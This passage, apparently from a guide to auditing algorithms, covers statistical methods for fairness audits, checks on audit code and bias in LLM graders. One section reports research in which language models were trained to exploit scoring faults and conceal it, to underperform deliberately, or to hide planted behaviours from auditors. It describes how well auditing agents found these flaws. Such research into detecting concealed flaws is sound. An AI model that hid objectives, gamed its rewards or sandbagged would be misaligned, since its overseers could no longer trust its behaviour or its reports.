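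The method builds the search for the worst group into the margin of error. The auditor redraws the sample many times and, each time, finds how far every group's result moves from its original value. After scaling these movements for group size, the auditor records only the largest. The value that 95% of these maximums stay below, *t*, then sets the limit for every group:

lower limit = measured disparity − *t* × scale

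The scale is roughly proportional to 1/√(group size) for all but the smallest groups. The limits can be tighter than Bonferroni's because results for overlapping groups vary together across the redrawn samples.

The method gives a more detailed picture of COMPAS than the original dispute did. With 90% confidence, Black defendants labelled high risk were at least 1.87 percentage points more likely to reoffend than white defendants with the same label. This supports Northpointe's claim that a high score was no less predictive of reoffending for Black defendants. The researchers used the looser standard for flagging, which allows about 10% of flags to be false. They flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25 for a false positive rate at least 5 points above average, and women for a low PPV.

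The guarantee is weaker in small samples. In simulations with 200 cases, the limits should all have held in 90% of trials, but they did so in only 81% to 87%. Auditors can also certify fewer groups when the sample is small. In one simulation, they could certify only 15% of the deserving groups with 100 cases, compared with 71% with 1,600. The limits cover only the groups and the metric the auditor chose.

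### Stopping early

Auditors often receive data gradually. If they run a test every month and stop once the gap is significant, they will flag a fair tool more often than the test's significance level implies. An auditor who checks five times at equal intervals, each at the 5% level, will flag a fair tool about 14% of the time. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) reports false alarm rates above 50% in some cases when an ordinary test was repeated without correction.

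Their alternative treats the audit as a series of bets against the tool's fairness. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and looks at one man's and one woman's result at a time. Before each pair, the auditor chooses a number *λ*, and the stake is then multiplied by

1 + *λ* × (man's result − woman's result)

where advancing counts as 1 and rejection as 0. With *λ* = 0.2, the stake grows by 20% if only the man advances, shrinks by 20% if only the woman does, and otherwise stays the same. If the tool is fair, gains and losses balance on average, and a theorem known as Ville's inequality says that the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor flags the tool if it does.

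The auditor supplies a stream of results from both groups, an error level and a rule for choosing *λ* from past results. With the error level set at 5%, the chance of ever flagging a fair tool is at most 5%, however often the auditor checks the results and whenever they stop. If the true rates are 50% and 40%, the stake takes about 300 pairs on average to reach 20 with the best *λ*, 0.2. A real auditor has to learn *λ* along the way and will need more pairs. The expected number of pairs is roughly proportional to 1/gap², or 1/(gap − tolerance)² if the auditor allows a tolerance. The method can also handle samples that over-represent some people, and tools that change during the audit.

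This kind of audit can only flag a tool. If the stake never reaches 20, the tool may be fair or the auditor may have stopped too soon.

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) tested a procedure that can also end in a pass. At each step, the auditor compares how well the data fit a gap above the tolerance with how well they fit a gap below it, and stops when one fits much better. The procedure gave these results on models that predict income, with a tolerance of 5 points, at most 4,000 queries and 20 runs per audit.

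| True gap between men and women | Average queries | Correct verdict | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.2 points in selection rates | 191 | 100% | 0% |
| 9.2 points in selection rates | 2,349 | 75% | 25% |
| 7.5 points in true positive rates | 2,751 | 20% | 80% |
| 2.0 points in true positive rates | 2,711 | 70% | 30% |

Stopping early saves a lot of work when the gap is far from the tolerance, but little when it is close. The paper compares early stopping with audits that always use the full budget, which were right in 95% to 100% of runs. In the third row, however, the full budget was the entire pool from which the researchers calculated the true gap, so that audit could hardly have been wrong. The stopping thresholds also have no proven error rate, and the auditor wrongly flagged one compliant model in 2 of 20 runs.

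### How much data, access and compute?

Model developers often resist giving auditors access to a model's internal workings, so it matters whether more data could replace that access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (November 2026) varied access, data and compute in simulated audits. In each audit, they trained a small neural network as the auditor and used its size to represent compute. Whether more data could replace access depended on what the audit was meant to determine.

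Data and compute mattered most for estimating a fairness gap. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps between two groups. With a reasonably large auditing network, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while seeing inside the classifier cut it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between the classifier's outputs, which anyone with query access can see.

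Whether auditors could detect manipulation, where a developer secretly returns the model's answer to a different question, depended on their access to the model. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, however much data they had. Auditors with access to internal layers did better, and extra queries helped them up to about 100 per model.

Access to one internal layer improved the detection of lies by four large language models and reduced the number of transcripts needed. With 3,000 transcripts but no internal access, the average AUC was 0.90. With one internal layer, it was 0.92 from only 100 transcripts and 0.98 from 3,000. But for types of lie absent from the training data, the average AUC fell to 0.67 even with full access and the most data, and more data often lowered it.

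The auditing network had learned from more than 1,000 similar classifiers with known gaps, which no auditor of a single hiring tool has, so its results don't show that 100 queries are enough for a fairness audit. With 50 people per group and selection rates near 50%, estimating the gap by counting results gives an average error of about 8 percentage points. The paper's contour charts are also too favourable, because they show the best of 64 runs, picked by their results on the test data. The largest gap among many groups is too large for the same reason.

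Pitsiorlas and colleagues found that seeing the model's raw scores cut the queries for the 9.2-point gap from 2,349 to 708, but their auditor was then comparing average raw scores, with a different threshold. Two groups can differ in average score without differing in selection rate, so this result need not contradict the finding on access. For true positive rates, raw scores did not consistently reduce the number of queries. An auditor who needs a verdict on the model's decisions should plan for the sample size that testing those decisions requires.

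### What to ask for beside a headline number

A headline such as "impact ratio 0.8" or "no significant difference" is of little use without the figures below. In the hiring example, those figures show that the auditor can't justify either a pass or a fail.

| Figure | In the example |
|---|---|
| The counts behind each rate | 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women |
| The 95% interval for the gap and the ratio | −4 to 24 points, and 0.59 to 1.09 |
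| The smallest gap the auditor had an 80% chance of detecting | About 20 points |
| The margin for a claim of equality, and when the auditor set it | None, so the auditor can't claim equality |
| The number of groups, metrics and cut-offs compared, including unreported ones | One comparison |
| For a largest gap, the gap that chance alone would produce | Not needed with only two groups and a planned comparison |
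| The number of independent cases, if the auditor reused people or prompts | 200, since each applicant appears once |
| The rule for when to stop collecting data | A fixed total of 200 applicants |

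## Testing the audit procedure on cases with known answers

A large sample does not help if the audit's code computes the wrong thing. Readers can rarely spot such a bug in the published numbers, because a broken program usually still prints a plausible result. A reviewer can look for bugs by reading the code and its raw output, then running the whole procedure on systems whose faults they already know.

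### Faults in the audit's own code

Li and colleagues recorded the faults they found in their own audit, which tested whether five safety benchmarks respond to what they should measure. The benchmarks were TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), BBQ and CrowS-Pairs (social stereotypes), ToxiGen (toxic language) and XSTest (needless refusals). The team ran 200 items from each on two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which gave ten results.

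They edited each item in three ways and measured how much the score moved. Format edits change the layout, semantic edits reword the text, and attribute edits change what the item is about, for example by turning a toxic sentence into a harmless one. They summarised each result as

ratio = change from attribute edits ÷ the larger of the changes from format and semantic edits

and never let the denominator fall below 0.01. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the score responds more to substance than to wording. Five kinds of fault could distort this ratio without leaving any sign in it.

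Some edits never reached the models. One was meant to change the labels on the answer options. The team had fixed the program that displayed the prompts, but the scoring program built its own prompts in a separate file. On TruthfulQA and BBQ, every prompt the scoring program built with this edit was identical to the original. Checking the display program would have missed the problem, because only 0.2% and 1.8% of its edited prompts were unchanged.

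The answer extractor also failed. It searched the model's free text for a recognisable answer, but for Qwen on TruthfulQA it found one for only 44% of items and counted the other 56% as wrong. An edit that changed only the model's writing style could therefore change the score.

Each CrowS-Pairs item pairs a more stereotypical sentence with a less stereotypical one, and the code treated the more stereotypical one as correct. Mistral's score of 99% therefore looked like near-perfect fairness but meant that the model almost always preferred the stereotype. On TruthfulQA, the correct answer always came first, which rewards a model that tends to pick the first option, and one early run scored 100%.

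Li and colleagues introduced the third scoring fault while fixing the edits that had not reached the models. Their new program for ToxiGen compared the probabilities that a model gave to the words for "toxic" and "not toxic", but it had access to only the 50 most likely next words. Usually neither word was among them, so the program defaulted to the most common answer. Format and semantic edits then changed the score by exactly zero. Attribute edits changed it by 0.2, but only because the correct answers had changed. The formula would give a ratio of 0.2/0.01 = 20, even though the score reflected almost nothing about the model. The team caught this only by looking at the raw probabilities. An effect of exactly zero across hundreds of items should make a reviewer suspicious.

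The code also broke the pairing between each item and its edited version when it estimated uncertainty. Suppose a model answers 120 of 200 items correctly, and 110 after an edit, because 14 answers became wrong and 4 became right. If the auditor treats the two sets as unrelated samples, the 95% interval for the change runs from −15 to 5 percentage points. Comparing each item with itself narrows the interval to between −9 and −1, which excludes zero, so the change is statistically significant. The evidence for this fault is weaker than for the other four, since it comes from a third model that the team later dropped.

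The last fault was in interpreting a score. BBQ is designed so that a fair model gives the same answer when the demographic group in a question changes. Qwen's score did not change under attribute edits, so its ratio was zero. It may have been guessing, since it scored only 34% on questions with three options, which is close to chance. Without that accuracy figure, someone who expects a high ratio would conclude that the benchmark is broken, and someone who knows how BBQ works might conclude that the model is perfectly fair.

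Li and colleagues turned these lessons into six checks that a result must pass before anyone treats it as confirmed.

| Check | What must hold | Built? |
|---|---|---|
| Edits and extraction | Fewer than 20% of edits leave the scored prompt unchanged, and the extractor reads at least 95% of answers. | Partly |
| Better than guessing | The original score beats a trivial baseline by at least two standard errors. | Yes |
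| Usable denominator | Format or semantic edits move the score by at least 0.02. | Yes |
| Paired uncertainty | The auditor resamples each item together with its edited versions. | Yes |
| Declared reading | The auditor states whether attribute edits should change the score. | No |
| Safe repairs | After every fix, the auditor inspects the raw output and adds a test that fails on the old code. | No |

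The audit confirmed none of the ten results, but it could not have confirmed any, because two of its six checks had not been built. The lack of confirmed results is therefore not evidence against the benchmarks. Three results were ineligible because the edits did not reach the scored text or the ratio did not suit the benchmark. Three others relied on unvalidated scoring methods, and two failed a numerical check. The two TruthfulQA results, with ratios of 13.0 and 8.3, passed every existing check and were classed as exploratory.

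This small case study of one type of audit shows that real auditors make such faults and that a repair can add one, but it cannot show how common they are. Li and colleagues want auditors to publish a log of every fault, including how they found it, which results it affected, what a reader would have seen, whether a repair introduced it, and how much the headline number changed after the fix. An empty log may only mean that nobody looked for faults.

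Reviewers can also use AI to look for scoring faults. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI models compare the instructions, reference solution, scoring script and software environment of each task in benchmarks for AI agents. In ScienceAgentBench, the instructions for one task were to analyse one data file, but the reference solution used another. A second task required a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the scoring script checked for names such as "Foscarnet". An agent that followed the instructions would fail both tasks. The benchmark's developers confirmed 12 defects, including these two, although nine subject experts had helped to check its 102 tasks.

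Measuring how many defects the models miss requires a set of known defects, so Tu and colleagues used 50 bioinformatics tasks in which experts had independently corrected 24 problems. Five AI models together found 20 of the 24, at a total cost of less than $15. The study did not establish how many of the models' other reports were false alarms, so someone who knows the benchmark still has to check each one.

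### When an AI model does the grading

Safety auditors often use an AI model to grade a chatbot's replies, because people cannot read them all. The grader makes mistakes in both directions. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out what those mistakes do to a score. If the grader is looking for refusals, then on average

reported share = true share × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

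where sensitivity is the share of refusals that the grader recognises and specificity the share of other replies that it leaves unmarked. Take a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. A chatbot that refuses 95% of dangerous requests will get a score of 87%, and one that refuses 60% will get 66%. The grader makes the better chatbot look worse and the worse one look better, and it shrinks a gap of 35 points to 21.

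If the auditor knows both rates, the formula can be reversed:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the second chatbot this gives (0.66 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.60, the right answer. To estimate the rates, the auditor has people label some of the replies without seeing the grader's decisions. The sample must include enough refusals to estimate the sensitivity and enough other replies to estimate the specificity. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with this same grader and a reported share of 30%, it takes about 200 human labels to get a 95% interval less than 10 percentage points wide.

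With that many human labels, the auditor may not need the grader. Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. The correction removed most of the bias, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. None of the seven AI graders they compared was accurate enough on this task to beat an estimate from the human labels alone. Graders did better on an easier benchmark, so an auditor should compare the two approaches before choosing.

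The correction above also assumes that the grader makes the same mistakes everywhere, unlike the one that recognised more English refusals than Swahili ones. For each group or kind of prompt, the grader's error in the reported share is

bias = false positive rate × (1 − true share) − false negative rate × true share

and the error in the gap between two of them is one bias minus the other. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, measured this error in a study of how chatbots respond to pressure. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist. Follow-up prompts then asked them to reconsider, or pressed them to answer. An automatic scorer, which passed unclear replies to an AI grader, marked each reply that made an unsupported claim.

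The scorer had a high overall F1 of 0.916 on 288 replies, where F1 is an accuracy score from 0 to 1 that counts both misses and false positives. But its false positive rate was 2.6% for one type of prompt and 33.3% for another. Crayton compared prompts on 300 matched pairs of model and question. By the scorer's labels, expressing confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral prompt. By the reference labels, the difference was 2.3 points, with an interval from −3 to 8. Two other comparisons had the same direction under both sets of labels.

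These reference labels came from another AI model, not from people, so they could be wrong too. The 33.3% is only 7 of 21 replies, and differences this large between prompts could be due to chance. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in false positive rates would take, for each type of prompt, about 292 replies that contain no unsupported claim. The arithmetic holds despite these limits, so a reviewer needs the grader's error rates for each group, as with any other outcome labels.

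Even a few human labels can expose a large bias. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a constructed example of a student testing a "plain writing" mode for a chatbot. The LLM grader favours long answers and the new mode shortens them, so the student at first finds no benefit. The student then labels 15 random answers from each version, without knowing which version produced them, and uses the labels to correct for the grader's bias. The corrected result shows that the new mode helps.

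The human labels may be unsound too. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) looked at three papers that had tested AI graders on SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings. The human raters had scored fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries at once. One paper had its grader use a scale of 1 to 3, another gave its grader no definition of fluency, and a third described the lowest score as "disfluency", which is a speech disorder. A grader could agree with the human ratings under such instructions, but it would be hard to say what that agreement measured.

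Many researchers skip these checks. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies, of which 36 reported no test for bias in the grader. Only one tested whether the grader preferred longer answers, and only one looked for demographic bias. The median study had two human evaluators. A reviewer should also ask whether the auditor has changed the grader's model or instructions since validating it, because the old error rates may no longer apply.

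### How a known-answer test works

A known-answer test checks whether the parts of an audit work together, which validating each part separately cannot show. The reviewer runs the complete procedure on some systems with known faults and others known to have none, then measures the share of faulty systems it flags (the detection rate) and the share of fault-free systems it flags (the false alarm rate). The reviewer needs both rates because a procedure that flags every system has a perfect detection rate.

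A dummy model is often enough to test scoring code. A dummy that always picks the first option should score no better than chance, but it would have scored 100% on the TruthfulQA data that listed the correct answers first. A dummy that changes its answer whenever its prompt changes will show whether prompt edits reach the model.

For a hiring audit, the reviewer can keep the tool's decisions and shuffle the applicants' group labels at random, so that any gap is due to chance. Suppose 90 of 200 applicants advance, and half of the applicants are women. An auditor who flags every impact ratio below 0.8 will flag about 12% of the shuffled data sets. To plant a fault, the reviewer can simulate a tool that advances 50% of men and 35% of women, a true impact ratio of 0.7. The same auditor will flag about 78% of the simulated data sets.

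Shuffling the labels tests only the steps that come after the shuffle. If the auditor guesses sex from first names, the reviewer should plant the fault before the guessing, so that the test includes errors in the guesses. The reviewer also needs to test the auditor on enough systems, because an auditor who flags none of 20 fault-free systems could still have a false alarm rate as high as 14%.

Shuffling also removes every difference between the groups, including harmless ones that a fair system would keep, such as differences in where people live. This may make the false alarm rate look lower than it would be in practice.

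### Simulated cities with known fairness

*A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) measures how much harmless geographic patterns affect an audit. The researchers simulated cities of 800 residents where a protected group is concentrated in some areas and a system makes decisions about people, as a lender might. In the fair cities, outcomes depend on merit and on a geographic pattern unrelated to the group, such as local labour markets. In the unfair cities, people in areas with more of the group are also more likely to get a bad outcome. The researchers simulated at least 500 cities of each kind and counted how often each version of the audit was right.

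The audit compares pairs of people with similar merit from different areas. It measures how often the person from the area with more protected residents gets the worse outcome, giving more weight to pairs whose merit is closer or whose areas differ more. Even a fair system scores above zero, because chance alone produces some pairs with this result, so the auditor needs to know what a fair system would score in the city being audited.

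An auditor who assumed that outcomes in a fair city depend only on merit flagged 15.9% of the fair cities. With the true fair model, the auditor flagged 5.3%, close to the 5% target. Clusters of bad outcomes sometimes coincide with the areas where the group lives, and an auditor who doesn't account for clustering will mistake this for discrimination.

Using a threshold from somewhere else caused more false alarms. The researchers set one that only 5% of fair cities without clustering would exceed, as a regulator might, and applied it to cities with clustering. They compared it with a threshold calibrated on the audited city:

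1. Fit a model of fair decisions to the city's own data, with some smooth variation across the map.
2. Use the model to generate 499 sets of fair outcomes for the same residents.
3. Compute the disparity for each set.
4. Flag the city if its real disparity would be among the top 5%.

| What the auditor knows about merit and where the group lives | Threshold | Fair cities flagged | Unfair cities flagged |
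|---|---|---|---|
| True values | Borrowed | 21.0% | 68.4% |
| True values | Calibrated on the city | 6.2% | 43.8% |
| Estimates | Borrowed | 9.2% | 27.4% |
| Estimates | Calibrated on the city | 3.4% | 22.4% |

A real auditor has only estimates, so the bottom two rows are the realistic ones. In those rows, calibration cut false alarms by almost two-thirds and lowered detection by 5 points. With true values, it lowered detection by about 25 points, although detection had been higher with the borrowed threshold because it flagged far too many cities of both kinds.

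The researchers picked two of the simulated cities to illustrate how one threshold can be wrong in both directions. Under the borrowed threshold of 0.0441, a fair city that scored 0.0468 would have failed, although its score was below its own threshold of 0.0508. An unfair city that scored 0.0405 would have passed, although its score was above its own threshold of 0.0396.

More data reduced the false alarms but did not eliminate them. With true values, the borrowed threshold flagged 25.0% of fair cities with 400 residents, 21.0% with 800 and 17.8% with 1,600. A larger sample measures each city more precisely, but the cities' geographies still differ.

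Calibration also requires a judgement about how much geographic variation is legitimate. With true values, an audit using a coarse map, which allowed only broad trends, raised false alarms in 10.4% of fair cities and detected 55.0% of unfair ones. With the somewhat finer map the researchers chose, the false alarm rate was 4.4% and the detection rate 46.6%. With a much finer map, the rates were 3.2% and 14.6%, because the audit treated most of the unfairness as ordinary local variation. Jafta and colleagues argue that a regulator should make this judgement before anyone sees the outcomes.

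### How much a pass should change someone's mind

Jafta and colleagues acknowledge that a pass from their audit is weak evidence of fairness. Suppose 10% of systems are unfair, and an audit has a detection rate of 22.4% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Among 1,000 systems, it will pass about 78 of the 100 unfair ones and 855 of the 900 fair ones. The chance that a system is unfair after a pass is

(0.10 × 0.776) / (0.10 × 0.776 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 8.3%

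The pass lowers the chance from 10% to 8.3%, which would hardly justify a certificate. If the detection rate were 90%, a pass would lower it to 1.2%.

A flag is more informative. The audit will flag about 22 unfair systems and 45 fair ones, so a flagged system has a 33% chance of being unfair, which is a good reason to investigate it.

By the same calculation, with the realistic rates from the simulated cities, calibrating the threshold raises the chance that a flag is right from 25% to 42%. The chance that a passed system is unfair stays at about 8%. Calibration therefore mainly protects fair systems from false accusations. To make a pass more reliable, the auditor needs to detect more of the unfair systems.

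The detection rate of 22.4% applies to one level of unfairness and one city size, and a more blatant fault would be easier to find. A reviewer should ask for the detection rate for the smallest fault that would matter, then repeat the calculation with a plausible range for the share of systems that are unfair. If the auditor has never measured detection, nobody can tell how strongly a pass suggests that a system is fair.

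### Searching language models for planted flaws

A language model may have a flaw that nobody has thought to measure, such as a secret loyalty to one country, so auditors have to search for it. Researchers test whether auditors can find such flaws by training one into a model on purpose. In a 2025 study of hidden objectives at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, researchers trained a model to pursue high training scores by exploiting faults in the scoring, and to conceal this. Four teams audited the model without knowing what the flaw was, and three found it. With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. In another 2025 exercise, auditors who could only query the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed.

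A team cannot repeat the exercise once it knows the answer, so later researchers replaced people with AI agents. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the Anthropic study, built 56 models from the open model Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour in two ways, on example conversations or on documents describing it, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

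The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned each target at length, then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. Another model counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tools.

| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Best tool, which has another model write varied text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
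| A tool that alters the model's internal state to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Easiest group of models (trained on documents, weaker training against confession), average across tools | 51.3% |
| Hardest group (trained on conversations, stronger training against confession), average across tools | 22.2% |

Extra tools sometimes made the agent perform worse. The altered models often generated confessions to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. For the hardest group, 9 of the 12 added tools lowered the success rate, and none raised it by more than about 2 points.

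Detection rates also varied widely between flaws. With ordinary chat, the agent found one behaviour, withholding information when users might harm animals, in 60 of 64 runs, but found another, agreeing with users who are wrong, in only 17 of 64. A single detection rate for "hidden behaviours" is therefore a poor guide to how often the agent finds any particular one.

All 56 models had a planted flaw, and the agent's instructions included this fact, so the benchmark cannot measure false alarms. Allowing ten guesses also makes the test easier than a real audit, which has to end in a finding. However, a stronger agent would probably find more flaws.

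*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) included eight fault-free models, trained to predict death or disability after a stroke, and three flawed copies of each. The flaws were an underestimated risk for one group of patients, a reversed risk factor, or a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary cut-off. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It had access only to their predictions, and its instructions did not mention planted flaws.

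The audit procedure found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so they count as only 24 independent tests, and the 95% interval for the detection rate is 80% to 99%. But the procedure also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models without a planted flaw. If any reported problem counts as a flag, the false alarm rate is 88%. If 10% of models were flawed, a flag would then raise the probability that a model is flawed only from 10% to 11%.

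That count is harsh, because most of the reports that failed the researchers' check described something the models really did, usually a jump in risk too small to pass. Only 15% of the checkable reports described something the check could not detect. The auditor also listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. Flagging only large problems might improve the results a lot, but the auditor would have to choose the cut-off in advance and test it on new models. Liu and Yang suggest having a program check each reported problem on the model before a person reads the report.

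### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

A detection rate from planted flaws applies to natural ones only if the two are about equally hard to find. The flaws Liu and Yang planted were large. In the underestimated group, for example, a patient with a 20% risk of death would get a prediction of about 8%. The instructions also named the three kinds of problem to look for. A simple script written to look for those kinds found all 24 flaws, and the AI auditor missed only the smallest of the reversed risk factors. The auditor's 96% detection rate is therefore likely too high for subtle or unexpected faults.

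Flaws planted in language models may also be unusually easy to find because they may be less spread out than flaws that develop during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on a narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internal workings. But planted flaws can be harder to find if researchers train the model to hide them. The AuditBench models often disclosed their flaws until the researchers trained them not to, and a model might not hide a flaw that developed naturally.

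Nobody yet knows which training method best imitates the flaws of future models, and the success rate in AuditBench more than halved between the easiest and hardest groups. A reviewer should therefore ask for detection rates by type of flaw and by how the researchers planted it, and give most weight to the lowest rate that seems realistic. It also helps to include some types of flaw that the auditor has not been told to expect, and some models that have no flaws. For older systems, the reviewer can check whether the procedure would have caught real faults that came to light after release.

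## Repeating the audit

Repeating an audit shows whether its finding about the audited system holds up, while a known-answer test shows how the procedure performs on systems the reviewer chose. There are four ways to repeat an audit, and each can reveal different problems.

| Repetition | What changes | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the same code | Only chance, such as the random seed | How much the result depends on luck | A bug that gives the same wrong answer every time |
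| Reanalysing the same data | The code and the analyst's choices | Processing errors, and results that depend on one choice | Faults in how the auditor collected the data |
| Repeating the audit at a later date | The date | Changes in the system | Faults in the audit's design |
| A second auditor starting afresh | Everything except the claim | Faults in the first auditor's sample, metric or code | Mistakes that both auditors make |

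### Rerun baselines

Most audits involve some chance. The code may draw a random sample, split the data at random or query a chatbot whose answers vary in wording. A random seed is the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices. Rerunning the code with the same seed checks whether the published files produce the published result. Rerunning it with new seeds shows how much the result varies by chance alone, and this variation is the rerun baseline.

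Suppose an auditor has a chatbot screen 400 résumés and finds an impact ratio of 0.82 for women. Ten reruns of the same prompt give ratios from 0.76 to 0.86. The auditor then adds a job description to the prompt, and the ratio falls to 0.78. This turns a pass under the four-fifths rule into a fail, but the change is well within the variation between reruns, so the job description may not have caused it. The original pass was also partly luck, since the same prompt can give a ratio below 0.8.

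Tomar measured a baseline for audits that recommend a method for making a model fairer. The models predicted facts such as income and employment from US census data. Each audit compared an ordinary model with four attempts to improve on it, then recommended one by a fixed rule. Tomar hid some or all of the group labels from the methods and checked whether the recommendation changed. It did in 37.3% of 22,400 comparisons.

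When Tomar kept all the labels and reran the audit with another seed, the recommendation changed even more often, in 53.8% of comparisons. The earlier figure is therefore not enough to show that missing labels make audits unstable, since the recommendations were unstable even with complete data. This may matter little if the competing methods are about equally good, but a reader should not assume that the recommended one is clearly better than the others.

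Tomar cautions that only one of the two comparisons kept the sample fixed. When he hid labels, the audit used the same people as before, but a new seed changed both the sample and the later random steps, so the 53.8% includes variation from sampling. A rerun on the same people would give a lower baseline. If that baseline were 30%, for example, hiding labels would look more disruptive than rerunning. Tomar also kept the labels available for measuring the gaps between groups, so the study does not show that an auditor can measure those gaps without them.

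A baseline can also show that an effect is real. One of the methods sets a different decision threshold for each group. It sometimes made a race or sex gap smaller but left some group defined by both race and sex worse off. In 73.4% of those cases, it also changed which of these combined groups had the lowest accuracy. Plain reruns changed that group in 58.4% of comparable cases, so ordinary reshuffling among groups with similar accuracy accounts for most of the 73.4%, but not for the remaining 15 points.

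Without any group labels, the recommendation changed in 60.2% of comparisons, which is above the baseline. Two of the methods have no effect without labels, so they produced the same model as using no method. The audit broke ties alphabetically, so it often recommended a different method when the model was identical. Once Tomar counted identical models as one, the rate fell to 43.7%. A reviewer should therefore ask for the tie-breaking rule as well as the baseline. Both are easy to provide, since the baseline only requires the auditor to rerun existing code.

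### The error in ProPublica's COMPAS file

Rerunning code cannot reveal a mistake that the code makes every time, so somebody has to go back to the data. ProPublica published the data behind its audit of COMPAS, and hundreds of researchers later used them in the dispute over fairness metrics. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the economist Matias Barenstein plotted the number of defendants in the file by the date they were scored. Among defendants scored from April 2014 onwards, the file included only those who had reoffended within two years.

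ProPublica's records ended in spring 2016, so nobody who received a score after early April 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica correctly left out these people if they had not reoffended, because they still might within two years of their score. But it kept those who already had, which added 998 reoffenders to the file.

| | ProPublica's file | Without the 998 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 3,251 | 2,253 |
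| Did not reoffend | 3,963 | 3,963 |
| Share who reoffended | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| False positive rate | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| Share of flags that were right (PPV) | 61% | About 52% |

The last figure assumes that COMPAS flagged the 998 as often as it flagged other reoffenders.

The correction does not change ProPublica's best-known finding. The error affected only reoffenders, so the false positive rates stay the same. COMPAS still wrongly flagged about 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend and 23% of white ones. Barenstein found that false negative rates hardly changed either. But the base rate and PPV were both too high, so any study that used the file to estimate how often defendants with a given COMPAS score reoffend has to redo its calculations. Northpointe's defence relied on that kind of evidence, although an error that inflates both groups' rates may not change the comparison between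 them.

A reviewer can look for this sort of error in a few minutes, without reading any code, by plotting the number of cases by date separately for each outcome. If one line stops suddenly and the other doesn't, the difference needs an explanation.

### How an auditor's choices steer a result

Barenstein's correction has a right answer, but many of an auditor's choices do not, such as whether to combine small groups or drop them, and which applicants to count as incomplete. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) cites work by Simson and colleagues in which choices like these led to different fairness scores for the same predictions.

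In their own experiment, Ceross and Zhu simulated audits that check whether updating a model has widened or narrowed the gap between two groups. Each audit used the bootstrap, and the experiment concerns how to turn its redrawn results into a 95% interval, a choice that few readers would notice. The percentile method, one of two common options, takes the middle 95% of the results. The other, the basic method, takes the mirror image of that range around the original estimate.

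Suppose the estimated change in the gap is −2 points and the middle 95% of redrawn results runs from −3.4 to 0.2. The percentile method uses that range as its interval, and the basic method gives −4.2 to −0.6. Both intervals are 3.6 points wide, so neither looks less precise. But if only changes of more than half a point matter, an auditor using the percentile method can't draw a conclusion, while one using the basic method reports that the update narrowed the gap.

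In one set of 2,000 simulated audits, the researchers knew the true change and could check the conclusions.

| | Percentile | Basic |
|---|---|---|
| Audits that reached a conclusion | 81 | 419 |
| Wrong conclusions | 3 | 43 |
| Intervals that contained the true change | 92.2% | 84.6% |

An auditor under pressure to report something definite has a reason to prefer the basic method, and could defend it as standard practice. In this single simulated setting, the basic method gave five times as many conclusions as the percentile method, but about one in ten was wrong, compared with one in 27 for the percentile method. Neither method is always better.

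An auditor has a similar choice in how to word the prompt. *Beyond the Binary Gender Bias in LLM Evaluated Insurance Claims* (2026) had six language models assess 1,388 vehicle claims under several prompt set-ups. None of the models treated men and women significantly differently when the prompt gave full information, as in a conventional audit, but three did under other set-ups. An auditor could honestly publish either result, and one who tried every set-up could choose which to publish.

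### Fixing the plan in advance

A plan written before the auditor sees any results limits this freedom. It should state the claim, the metric, the groups, the rules for excluding cases, the method for calculating intervals, the threshold, and when to stop collecting data. The reviewer then compares the plan with the published audit and asks about every difference.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, shows how this can work when the plan is imperfect. The study tested whether language models that choose start-ups for investment favour founders from elite universities. For the part that used six business pitches, Facchini froze a plan on 18 October 2026, before the first query. The plan's outcome was the amount invested in founders who received funding. But one model, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, favoured elite founders mainly by funding them more often, which that outcome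 does not measure.

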